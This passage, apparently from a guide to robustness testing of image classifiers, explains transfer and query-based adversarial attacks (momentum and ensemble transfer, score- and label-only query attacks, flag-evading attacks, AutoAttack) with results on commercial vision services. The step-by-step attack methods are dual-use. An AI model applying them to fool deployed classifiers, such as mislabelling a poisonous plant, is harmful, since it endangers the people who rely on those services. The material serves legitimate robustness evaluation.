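| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum with resized and padded copies (DIM) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| Momentum with shuffled and rotated blocks (BSR) | 99.0 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 54.3 | 84.7 |
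| Transformations with random perturbations (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

I-FGSM fooled the substitute, ResNet-50, on almost every image but transferred worse than a single-step attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the perturbation exploits details that only the substitute has. Adding momentum raised transfer slightly above the single-step level. Many later attacks did no better than older ones when all were run under the same settings, so a recent publication date is a poor reason to choose an attack.

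These percentages include images that a network would have misclassified without any attack. One adversarially trained network in the comparison misclassified 39.7% of images under I-FGSM, 40.6% under MI-FGSM and 41.4% under DIM. Because the error rate barely changed between attacks, most of these errors probably existed without them. A tester can exclude such images, as Dong and colleagues do, by first sending the originals to the service and counting success only on those it labels correctly.

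### Transformed copies and several substitutes

Testers have two common ways to stop a perturbation from depending on details of one substitute. The first is to compute the gradient on altered copies of the current image, often several at each step, and average the results:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J\big(T_i(x_t), y\big)$$

Each $T_i$ is a transformation that leaves the subject recognizable to the substitute, such as resizing, shifting or changing the brightness. A perturbation that works only at exact pixel positions contributes little to the average. The tester uses $\bar g_t$ in place of the ordinary gradient in the momentum formula. DIM, in the table, uses one randomly resized and padded copy at each step. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. The tester uses the copies only to compute the gradient and sends the service $x$ plus the perturbation,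 so the bound limits the perturbation but not how much the copies differ from the original. Averaging over $N$ copies takes about $N$ times as much computation, but no extra requests to the service.

The second way is to attack several substitutes at once. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities $p_k$ that the substitutes assign to each label, with weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to one. For a target label $y^*$, they searched for an image $x'$ that makes

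$$-\log \sum_{k} \alpha_k \, p_k(y^* \mid x')$$

as small as possible, with an optional penalty for distortion. An untargeted attack instead pushes the average probability of the right label down. For a test with a fixed bound, the tester can put the combined loss into the PGD or momentum formula.

They tested the idea by attacking four of their five classifiers together and submitting the resulting images to the fifth. In the untargeted case, the fifth classifier labelled at most 6% of the images correctly, compared with 5% to 39% when the attack used one substitute and a larger distortion. In the targeted case, it returned the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images, compared with at most 4% when the attack used one substitute and a smaller distortion. The root-mean-square change was about 17 steps of the 8-bit scale for the untargeted images and about 30 for the targeted ones. An $L_\infty$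 bound of 8/255 would have limited it to at most eight steps.

The 2026 comparison found a similar gain at its fixed bound. Replacing ResNet-50 with four convolutional substitutes raised the momentum attack's misclassification rate from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. ViT still classified about two thirds of the images correctly when all four substitutes were convolutional, so a laboratory that doesn't know the service's design would do well to include at least one transformer.

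### Results on commercial services

Liu and colleagues also sent altered images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and labels they didn't know. They used 100 photographs that Clarifai had labelled acceptably. In the targeted attacks, 57% of the images made on VGG-16 received labels unrelated to the true subject, and 2% received labels close to the target. For images made on four substitutes, the figures were 76% and 18%. Those images were also more distorted, by about 31 steps compared with 24, which may account for part of the difference. The researchers judged the labels by eye, without preparing a list of acceptable answers first.

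Mao and colleagues ran a larger and more systematic test on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They combined nine attacks with different substitutes and training methods, and applied each of the 180 combinations to 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. This produced 36,000 altered images with an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.1, or about 25/255. For attacks that used ResNet substitutes, the average misclassification rate was 23.2% on Google, 7.1% on AWS, 19.3% on Baidu and 6.4% on Aliyun.

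Mao and colleagues decided what counted as an error by listing acceptable labels for each class and service and setting a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for the other two services. Very broad labels on a list, such as "sports" for a baseball, make a service look better than it is. Mao and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the services.

The averages also mix good and bad attacks. In Mao and colleagues' statistical analysis, FGSM raised the misclassification rate by 7.3 percentage points over a reference attack, while PGD without a random start raised it by only 0.3 points. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which finds very small perturbations and fooled the substitutes every time, lowered the rate by 4.7 points. They advise trying FGSM first, but they didn't test attacks that use momentum or transformed copies of the image.

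Later tests with such methods produced much higher rates. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) used a ResNet-50 substitute against three commercial services. The momentum attack changed the top label on 55.4% of images on average, and the strongest attack did so on 87.6%. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports rates of 74% to 86% for three attacks on Baidu and Aliyun from a transformer substitute. That test used only 50 images, so each rate has a margin of error of about ten points or more, and the ranking of the three attacks could be due to chance.

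Targeted attacks now transfer to services as well. *S⁴ST* (2024) describes a test on Google, Azure and Baidu that used 500 altered images per service, made from 100 photographs and five target labels. The services returned the target label or a synonym for 69.6% of the images when the substitute model was a single ResNet-50, and for 91.7% when there were several substitutes. The label could appear anywhere in the answer, which is easier to achieve than ranking first. As a control, the researchers sent unaltered photographs to Baidu, which never returned the target.

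*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports the success of untargeted attacks on Baidu under two rules. One counts an attack as successful if the top label is wrong, and the other if the right label is missing from the top five. The paper's own attack beat the others by at least five percentage points under both rules, but five points is only three of the 60 photographs tested.

### Why a low success rate may reflect a poor substitute

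In the 2026 comparison, I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 caused ViT to misclassify 7.5% of the images, so a tester who ran only that attack might have reported a robust accuracy of 92.5%. OPS, with the same substitute and bound, reduced the accuracy of the same ViT network to 9.4%.

Changing the substitute can have a similar effect. One method in the comparison, DRA, fine-tunes ResNet-50 before attacking it, so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training images more closely. Images made on the fine-tuned network fooled ViT 75.3% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the momentum attack on the ordinary ResNet-50. The adversarially trained network's error rate rose from 40.6% to 70.8%, so even its apparent resistance was due in large part to the substitute. On commercial services, the tester sees only the result. One attack in the 2025 test with ResNet-50 succeeded on 11.6% of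 images on Alibaba's service, and on 31.1% after the researchers improved how it computed the perturbation.

No reliable rule is known for recognizing a good substitute in advance, and Mao and colleagues conclude that finding one takes trial and error. In their tests, greater depth didn't consistently help. Images made on VGG-16 fooled the services more often than images made on the shallower VGG-11 and VGG-13 or the deeper VGG-19. No family of architectures was best throughout. Substitutes pretrained on all of ImageNet were more accurate, but they produced slightly worse untargeted attacks and slightly better targeted ones.

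Testers can do much of the trial and error on their own models, without querying the service. They can hold out one model, use the others to make adversarial images, and measure how often those images fool the held-out model. If the images rarely fool it, a low success rate on the service is weak evidence that the service is robust. A high rate on the held-out model suggests that the attack transfers, but the service may still differ from every model the testers have.

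Comparing an attack with random noise gives a second check. Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down at random by the full 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns per image until the substitute misclassified the result. The services misclassified 39.1% (Google), 16.5% (AWS), 36.7% (Baidu) and 25.4% (Aliyun) of the resulting images, well above the averages for the nine attacks. This noise has the largest $L_2$ norm the bound allows, whereas many of those attacks leave most values almost unchanged. If an attack does no better than noise of the same size, the substitute's gradient probably contributed nothing useful.

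### What the parties should agree

The plan should identify each substitute by its architecture, weights file and any fine-tuning. "ResNet-50" alone could mean the ordinary network or the fine-tuned one that raised the error rate on ViT fivefold. For the plant service, three substitutes might be a convolutional network, a transformer and a fine-tuned version of either.

The substitutes' training data should have its own entry. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include few flowering plants, so a standard ImageNet model has no gradient that separates "foxglove" from "comfrey". The laboratory would have to train its substitutes on labelled plant photographs, which should not include any of the 10,000 test images. If the provider supplies some of its own training data, the substitute may resemble the hidden model more closely, but the test then assumes that an attacker has that data too. The parties should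 decide whether such an attacker is realistic.

For each attack, the plan should state the number of steps, the step size, any random starts, the decay factor, and the transformations with the number of copies. More steps are not always better, as the results for I-FGSM showed, so the parties can't just choose the largest number they can run. The laboratory can tune these settings on its own models and write them into the plan before it sends any altered image to the service.

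The park authority also has to decide whether the test is targeted. An untargeted test counts any wrong species as a success, including another poisonous plant that would trigger the same warning. A targeted test could measure how often the classifier labels foxglove as comfrey, the mistake most likely to hurt someone, but it needs the target labels in advance and usually more computation. Wang, Ge and colleagues used 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones. Even with the extra steps, targeted BSR made VGG-16 return the chosen label on only 27.2% of images, while untargeted BSR made it misclassify 96.8%. A low targeted success rate is therefore weak evidence that the service would resist an untargeted attack.

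## Query attacks and the query limit

In a query attack, the tester submits an altered image to the service, uses the reply to choose the next alteration, and repeats this until the service misclassifies the image or the agreed number of requests runs out. Basic query attacks don't use a substitute model, so a poor substitute can't make the test miss a weakness, but each image may take hundreds or thousands of requests instead of one.

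The number of queries an attack needs depends largely on how much information each reply contains. Google Cloud Vision returns confidence scores with its labels, while Google Photos shows only labels. If an alteration lowers the score for "foxglove" from 90% to 88%, a tester who sees the scores knows that it helped and can build on it, but one who sees only the label can't tell. IEEE calls query attacks score-based if they use the scores and decision-based if they use only the label.

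### Attacks that use confidence scores

A tester who can see scores can estimate the gradient without access to the model. The obvious way is to nudge each input value up and down and record how the score moves. That takes two requests per value, or 536,406 for one gradient of a 299 by 299 pixel colour image. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead nudge all the values at once in random directions. Their attack is targeted, and each round has five steps:

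1. Draw a random pattern $u$, with one number for each input value.
2. Submit $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$, where $\sigma$ is small, and record the target label's score for each.
3. Multiply $u$ by the difference between the two scores. The result points along $u$ if that direction raises the score, and the opposite way if it lowers it.
4. Repeat with more patterns and average the results.
5. Take a PGD step in the direction of the average, and bring the image back inside the bound.

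With $m$ patterns, and $P$ for the target label's score, the estimated gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[P(x + \sigma u_i) - P(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.001 and the two scores are 0.3012 and 0.3010. The score then rises at a rate of 0.0002/0.002 = 0.1 along $u$, so $u$ has a weight of 0.1 in the average. One pattern gives little information about the true gradient, but averaging many patterns tends to cancel out the parts unrelated to it. For an untargeted attack, the tester lowers the correct label's score instead.

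Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier at an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.05, restricting what the attack could see.

| What the attack could see | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When all the scores were visible, each step took 50 queries, so the median attack needed 231 steps. When only the top label was visible, the target label would not have appeared in the replies for the original photograph, so the researchers started from a picture of the target class and gradually blended in the original. When no scores were available, they submitted 50 slightly noisy copies of each image and used the share that received the target label in place of its score, which multiplied the number of queries for every gradient estimate by 50.

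A tester can't always copy these settings. A $\sigma$ of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 8-bit scale. If the service accepts only 8-bit files, rounding erases the change to about 95% of the values in an original photograph. Scores rounded to whole percentages would also hide a difference as small as 0.0002. The tester then needs a larger $\sigma$, which makes the gradient estimate cruder.

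Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, propose random changes to square patches and keep those that help. The $L_\infty$ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel up or down by the full bound $\varepsilon$, chosen at random.
2. Submit the image and compute the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label.
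3. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, add either $2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ to every value in the square, then clip the values back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Submit the new image. Keep the change if the margin fell, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with gradually smaller squares until the margin is negative, which means the label is wrong, or the query limit stops the attack.

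For example, with a bound of 8/255, a value that was originally 100 might now be 92. Adding 16 gives 108, which is the opposite edge of the allowed range. If the value is already 108, adding 16 gives 124, and clipping returns it to 108. On a 224 by 224 pixel image with a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from 50 pixels across to 3.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a bound of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. It failed on 0.3% of the images that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the initial stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images. The square shape also reduces the number of queries. When the researchers instead changed the same number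 of scattered pixels, with a random direction for each value, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. They explain that convolutional networks process an image in small square patches, so a compact change alters more of these patches in full.

These attacks were untargeted, so their query counts can't be compared directly with those of Ilyas and colleagues. The classifiers also hadn't been trained to resist attacks. On an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. This lowered its robust accuracy to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% that the best white-box attack had achieved.

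### Attacks that use only the label

Small changes to the original photograph usually don't change the label, so a tester who can't see scores gets no guidance from them. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the service already misclassifies, however distorted, and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which takes a random walk along the boundary between right and wrong answers:

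1. Draw every pixel value at random until the service returns a wrong label. For a targeted attack, start from a picture of the target class instead.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same, and submit the result.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and submit again. Keep the new image only if the label remains wrong.
4. Adjust the step sizes. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the label wrong, shorten them. If half or more do, lengthen them.
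5. Repeat from step 2 until the steps towards the original shrink almost to nothing or the query limit stops the attack.

On ResNet-50, the attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge. The final perturbations were smaller than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had full access to the model. Most of the progress came early. In one targeted example, the image was clearly a cat to human viewers after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

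The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both the accepted and the rejected steps to estimate which way the boundary faces:

1. Start from an image with a wrong label, such as the original with heavy noise added.
2. Search along the line between this image and the original for the point where the label changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the point to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.
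3. At that point, submit many copies with small random changes. Add up the changes that produce a wrong label and subtract those that produce the right one.
4. Step in the resulting direction, further into the region of wrong labels, and shorten the step if the new image gets the right label.
5. Search along the line to the original again, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the query limit stops the attack.

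With $B$ random changes $u_b$ of size $\delta$, the direction in step 3 is

$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

where $\phi$ is 1 for a wrong label and −1 for the right one. The estimate works only close to the boundary. Further away, all the copies get the same answer and the sum contains no information about direction. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes HopSkipJump as achieving smaller median perturbations and a higher success rate than the Boundary Attack.

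The starting image can affect what the result means. A plant-recognition service may return no label for random noise, which counts as an error under the park authority's rule that the top label must be the right species. An attack that starts from noise may then end with a foxglove photograph for which the service returns no label, rather than a wrong one. A targeted attack that starts from a photograph of comfrey avoids this.

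### Where the bound enters

Square Attack needs a bound because $\varepsilon$ determines the size of every change it tries. Almost every pixel value it submits either differs from the original by exactly $\varepsilon$ or lies at the edge of the pixel range. Gradient estimation with PGD also needs a bound, because it moves the image back within that bound whenever a step goes outside it. The result for each image is a success or a failure at that bound, and testing a different bound generally takes another run.

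The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump don't need a bound. They return the smallest perturbation they found, and the tester then compares its norm with the bound. Dong and colleagues count the attack as a failure if the norm exceeds the bound. If HopSkipJump returns $L_\infty$ distances of 3/255, 6/255 and 12/255 for three photographs, it succeeds on one of them at 4/255 and on two at 8/255, so one run gives a result for every bound. Dong and colleagues get the same information from a fixed-bound attack by searching for the smallest bound at which it succeeds on each image, which takes several runs.

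The attack must minimise distance in the agreed norm. HopSkipJump has separate versions for $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, while the original Boundary Attack minimises only $L_2$. A perturbation with a small $L_2$ norm can still change a few pixels by a large amount, so an $L_2$ attack may miss images that an $L_\infty$ attack would cause to be misclassified at 4/255.

Stopping a label-only attack as soon as the perturbation falls within the bound saves queries, but the tester then doesn't learn whether the attack would have succeeded at a smaller bound.

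### How to count queries

Under IEEE's clause on adversarial tests, an attack ends when the service misclassifies the image or the number of queries reaches the required maximum. The tester then calculates the success rate and the average number of queries. The clause leaves two gaps that a test plan should fill.

The plan should specify when an attack ends by defining success as a wrong label within the agreed bound, and it should count every query up to that point. Otherwise, the rule, read literally, would stop the Boundary Attack at its first wrong label, when the image is still random noise, and record a success after perhaps one query.

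The standard also doesn't specify whether failed attacks count toward the average. Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same five images with a limit of 1,000 queries.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Image 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Image 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Image 4 | failed at 1,000 | 700 |
| Image 5 | failed at 1,000 | 900 |
| Success rate | 60% | 100% |
| Average over successes | 67 | 360 |
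| Average with failures counted as 1,000 | 440 | 360 |

Attack B does at least as well as attack A on every image, yet its average query count over successes is more than five times as high, because it includes the two hard images that attack A never broke. The same distortion can make a robust service look weak, because if a provider's improvements defeat every attack that used to take 500 queries, the average over the remaining successes falls.

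Andriushchenko and colleagues encountered this problem with the $L_2$ version of Square Attack. On Inception-v3 it averaged 1,100 queries per success, compared with 651 for an older attack called SimBA. But Square Attack failed on 7.1% of the images and SimBA on 35.5%. When they counted only images on which every compared attack succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA averaged 647.

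Counting each failure as the full query limit makes the average depend on that limit. If attack A still failed on images 4 and 5 at a limit of 10,000, its average would rise from 440 to 4,040. The tester can avoid this by also reporting the success rate at several query counts, as Dong and colleagues do with a curve. In the example, both attacks have a success rate of 60% after 100 queries, but only attack B's rate rises after that.

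### Results on commercial services

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for a varying number of labels. The scores didn't add up to one, and the researchers had no list of all possible labels. They altered a photograph of skiers within an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.1, or about 25/255, and the service returned "dog" as its top label, with a score of 91%. This shows that the attack can work, but one example can't establish a success rate, and the researchers don't report how many queries it took.

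Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on two Clarifai models, which recognize over 500 brands and over 10,000 celebrities respectively. Clarifai returned scores, but the attack didn't use them. The researchers counted a different name or no name as a success, and they show five altered images for each model. The Clarifai models were generally harder to fool than standard ImageNet classifiers. Most of the perturbations had a mean squared change between 0.001 and 0.01, or a root-mean-square change of about 8 to 25 steps on the 8-bit scale. These images would have counted as failed attacks at an $L_\infty$ bound of 4/255, because the largest change in an image can't be smaller than its root-mean-square change.

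In *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Brunner (2022) caused Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition, Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision to miss pedestrians in images. The attack speeds up the search for adversarial examples by using knowledge about natural images and, optionally, gradients from a substitute model.

Good substitutes can greatly reduce the number of queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision that used 20 substitute models and an $L_\infty$ bound of 12/255. It succeeded on 91% of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries. Any change in the top label counted as a success, even a change to another label that also fits the picture, so the success rate might be lower under the park authority's stricter rule.

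More recent label-only attacks also need far fewer queries than the early ones. The 2026 attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues needed at most 3,000 queries per image, while the attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million at the same bound, although the earlier attack had to produce a particular label. A limit of 1,000 queries may therefore be enough for Square Attack on an ordinary classifier but too low for a label-only attack.

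### Requests, days and cost

A query attack on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 queries per image can send up to 10 million requests. Chen and colleagues report that Google Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai's 2018 prices started at $2.40 per thousand requests after the first 2,500, which were free. The table uses these two figures as examples and ignores the free requests. The parties should replace them with the current terms of the service they are testing.

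| Images | Maximum requests | Time at 1,800 per minute | Cost at $2.40 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 million | 3.9 days | $24,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 9.3 hours | $2,400 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 1.9 hours | $480 |

These figures are for one attack. IEEE's annex lists 16 query attacks that "should be tested", and running them all on 10,000 images would take up to 160 million requests, or about two months at this rate. The park authority's two query attacks have a higher limit of 3,000 and could take 23 days, but the plan allows seven.

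The actual number of requests is usually lower, because an attack can stop when it succeeds. If Square Attack averaged 73 queries per image, as it did on ResNet-50, 10,000 images would take 730,000 requests. If half of the images withstood the attack and the rest took 100 queries each, the total would be 5.5 million. A robust service therefore takes more requests to test than a weak one, and the parties should budget for the maximum.

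The simplest way to reduce the total number of queries is to test a random subset of the images, though this widens the margin of error. Dong et al. and Andriushchenko et al. both used 1,000 ImageNet images. IEEE recommends 10,000 images for the accuracy test and requires the tester to use the same images for the adversarial tests. Using 1,000 images for every test therefore departs only from the recommendation, while measuring accuracy on 10,000 images and running query attacks on 1,000 of them departs from the requirement. In either case, the tester should draw the subset before seeing any attack results and state its size in the report.

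Testers can also reduce the number of queries by running the transfer attacks first and using query attacks only on the images that survive. If the transfer attacks break 6,000 of the 10,000 images, the query attacks run on only 4,000. This doesn't lower the measured share of images that withstand every attack, but the test no longer gives each query attack's success rate on the full set.

The budget for 10,000 images shouldn't be the only basis for the query limit. At the same price per request, a prankster who cares about one foxglove photograph can send 100,000 requests for $240, a hundred times as many as a limit of 1,000 allows. The tester can check how much this matters by attacking 100 images with a limit of 10,000, which costs no more than attacking 1,000 images with a limit of 1,000. If the success rate keeps rising after the first 1,000 queries, the lower limit misses weaknesses.

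### Requests that the service flags

In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argue that some queries are riskier for an attacker than others, a difference that a plain query count ignores. For example, if a website uses a classifier to block pornographic images, an attacker trying to get one through must submit altered versions of it, and the website may slow or suspend the account whenever the classifier recognizes a version as pornographic.

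Label-only attacks are particularly exposed, because they work along the boundary between the two answers. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) puts the share of flagged requests in existing attacks at about half. Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that send between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged requests. Some of these increase the total number of requests only moderately, while others increase it a great deal. *Rewriting the Budget* notes that such stealthy attacks can send millions of unflagged requests for every hundred flagged ones, and proposes giving each type of request its own cost. If an unflagged request costs 1 and a flagged one costs $c$, then

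$$\text{total cost} = \text{unflagged requests} + c \times \text{flagged requests}$$

Suppose one attack sends 1,000 requests, of which 500 are flagged, and another sends 3,000, of which 100 are flagged. If each flagged request counts as $c$ unflagged ones, the first attack has the lower total only when $c$ is below 6. At $c = 20$, its total is 10,500 and the second attack's is 4,900.

This asymmetry hardly applies to the park authority's test, because a plant-recognition service has no reason to treat the answer "foxglove" as suspicious. The service might still block an account that submits thousands of nearly identical photographs, a defence that Chen and colleagues also mention. In the smaller run with account blocking enabled, the laboratory should record how many requests each attack sent before the first block and how many accounts the attack would have needed to finish.

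## Whether the chosen attacks are strong enough

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, so the parties need a way to judge whether the attacks are strong enough. They also have to decide how to combine the results of several attacks into one figure, because a poor method can hide misclassifications caused by the strongest attacks.

### Average and worst-case robustness

IEEE defines two summary metrics. Suppose the tester runs $K$ attacks on $M$ images, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the service labels image $i$ correctly under attack $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

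$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\,\prod_{j=1}^{K} c_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only if the service labels the image correctly under every attack. Suppose a service labels 100 test images correctly before any attack, and the tester then runs four attacks.

| Attack | Images it breaks | Correct under this attack |
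|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 20 | 80% |
| B | 21 to 40 | 80% |
| C | 41 to 60 | 80% |
| D | 1 | 99% |

With attacks A, B and C, average accuracy is 80% and worst-case accuracy is 40%. Adding the weak attack D raises the average to 84.75% but leaves the worst case at 40%. If D had instead broken image 61, which A, B and C had not broken, worst-case accuracy would have fallen to 39%. An extra attack can never raise worst-case accuracy, because an image counts as broken once any attack breaks it.

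Average accuracy across attacks doesn't determine worst-case accuracy. If A, B and C had all broken images 1 to 20, the average would still be 80%, but the worst case would also be 80%. If the classifier gets every image right before the attacks and $r_j$ is the share it still gets right under attack $j$, worst-case accuracy can be anywhere from $\max(0, 1 - \sum_j (1 - r_j))$ to the smallest $r_j$.

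The worst case across attacks is a better estimate of robust accuracy than the average, because measured robust accuracy is never lower than the true value and the worst case is never higher than the average. This holds only if all the attacks use the same norm and bound, so a test that uses two norms needs a separate worst-case figure for each.

If the robustness score is an average over attacks, the buyer has to contest every weak attack the provider proposes, because each one can raise the score. The buyer can accept them all if the score is the worst case, since adding a weak attack can't raise it and only takes time and requests. The provider can still raise a worst-case score by keeping strong attacks off the list, so the buyer should concentrate on finding which ones are missing.

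IEEE recommends both the average and the worst-case metric but requires neither. Its clause on adversarial tests lists the two metrics meant for ordinary corruptions, apparently by mistake, and refers to the subclause that defines the average but not the one that defines the worst case. A report that gives only the average could therefore conform to the standard. A buyer who wants the worst case should name it in the plan, as the park authority does.

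### The attacks in Annex A

IEEE's Annex A lists 12 transferable attacks in addition to the 16 query attacks mentioned earlier. The annex is informative, so the parties may choose from it or use other attacks. It is a reasonable source of candidates, but even the whole list would leave gaps.

Most of the 12 transferable attacks are full-access methods. The tester has to run them on a substitute model, and nothing in their design helps the resulting images fool a different model. Two attacks on the list, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the basic iterative method, transferred poorly in the tests described earlier. The main text of the standard recommends improving transfer by averaging gradients over transformed copies of the image or by attacking several substitutes at once, but none of the 12 listed attacks does either.

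Several entries are closely related. The basic iterative method, PGD and MI-FGSM all build on the fast gradient sign method. Among the query attacks, HopSkipJump and the Query Efficient Boundary-based Attack both build on the Boundary Attack. Near duplicates don't distort the worst-case result, but each counts as a full attack in an average, so four variants of one weak method give that method four times the weight.

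Some entries don't fit every bound. The park authority's bound is 4/255 in $L_\infty$, but the Decoupling Direction and Norm attack minimises the $L_2$ norm, and two others are designed for $L_1$. The Spatial Attack shifts parts of the picture instead of changing pixel values directly. Moving the edge of a dark leaf by one pixel against a bright sky can change a value by far more than 4/255.

Annex A also contains an error that could cause a dispute. Its entry for Fast Adaptive Boundary describes an attack on a network's internal layers and cites a paper by Sabour and colleagues. The entry for the Fast Feature Attack has almost the same description and the same citation. Researchers use the name Fast Adaptive Boundary for a different method, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the classifier's boundary. A plan that names only "Fast Adaptive Boundary" and refers to Annex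 A could refer to either attack. Citing the original paper and the software version for each attack removes the ambiguity.

The example evaluation in Annex B has a larger gap, because it omits all six query attacks in Annex A that need only labels. A laboratory that copied the example to test a service that returns only labels would have to add those attacks.

### AutoAttack

Many researchers chose AutoAttack for their own robustness tests. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because many published defences had looked strong only under badly tuned attacks. It combines four attacks, and their standard settings are given below.

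| Component | What it does | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | PGD that adjusts its own step size | 100 steps, one run |
| APGD with a targeted DLR loss | The same, aimed at particular wrong labels | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| Targeted FAB | Searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| Square Attack | Random changes to square patches, using scores only | 5,000 queries |

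The first component, APGD, fixes a weakness in ordinary PGD, whose result depends heavily on a step size that the tester has to choose. APGD starts with a step of twice the bound, or 16/255 for a bound of 8/255. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. It does the same if neither the highest loss nor the step size has changed since the last check.

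The second component deals with a failure of the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for $J$. Suppose a classifier gives three labels raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first label then has a probability of about 67%, and the gradient tells the attacker how to lower it. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's answers, but the probability now rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. An attack that follows this gradient goes nowhere. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids the problem:

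$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the raw score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The value is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5 for both the original and the multiplied scores. The targeted version uses a slightly different formula to aim at one wrong label. The choice of loss can greatly affect measured accuracy under attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, one classifier labeled 79.7% of images correctly under the cross-entropy version and 41.2% under the DLR version.

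AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds, so its result is the worst case over the four. The table gives results for four CIFAR-10 classifiers at a bound of about 8/255. Each classifier is named after the first author of the paper that proposed it. The averages are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Classifier | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | Average | Worst case |
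|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 46.7 | 44.0 |
| Wang | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 48.8 | 26.9 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 43.0 | 18.5 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 31.3 | 0.0 |

Wang's classifier is more robust than Madry's on average across the attacks, but much less robust in the worst case. Pang's classifier has an average of 31.3% even though two of the attacks broke every image. On Xiao's classifier, FAB broke no images, while Square Attack, which has no access to gradients, broke more than any of the three attacks that do.

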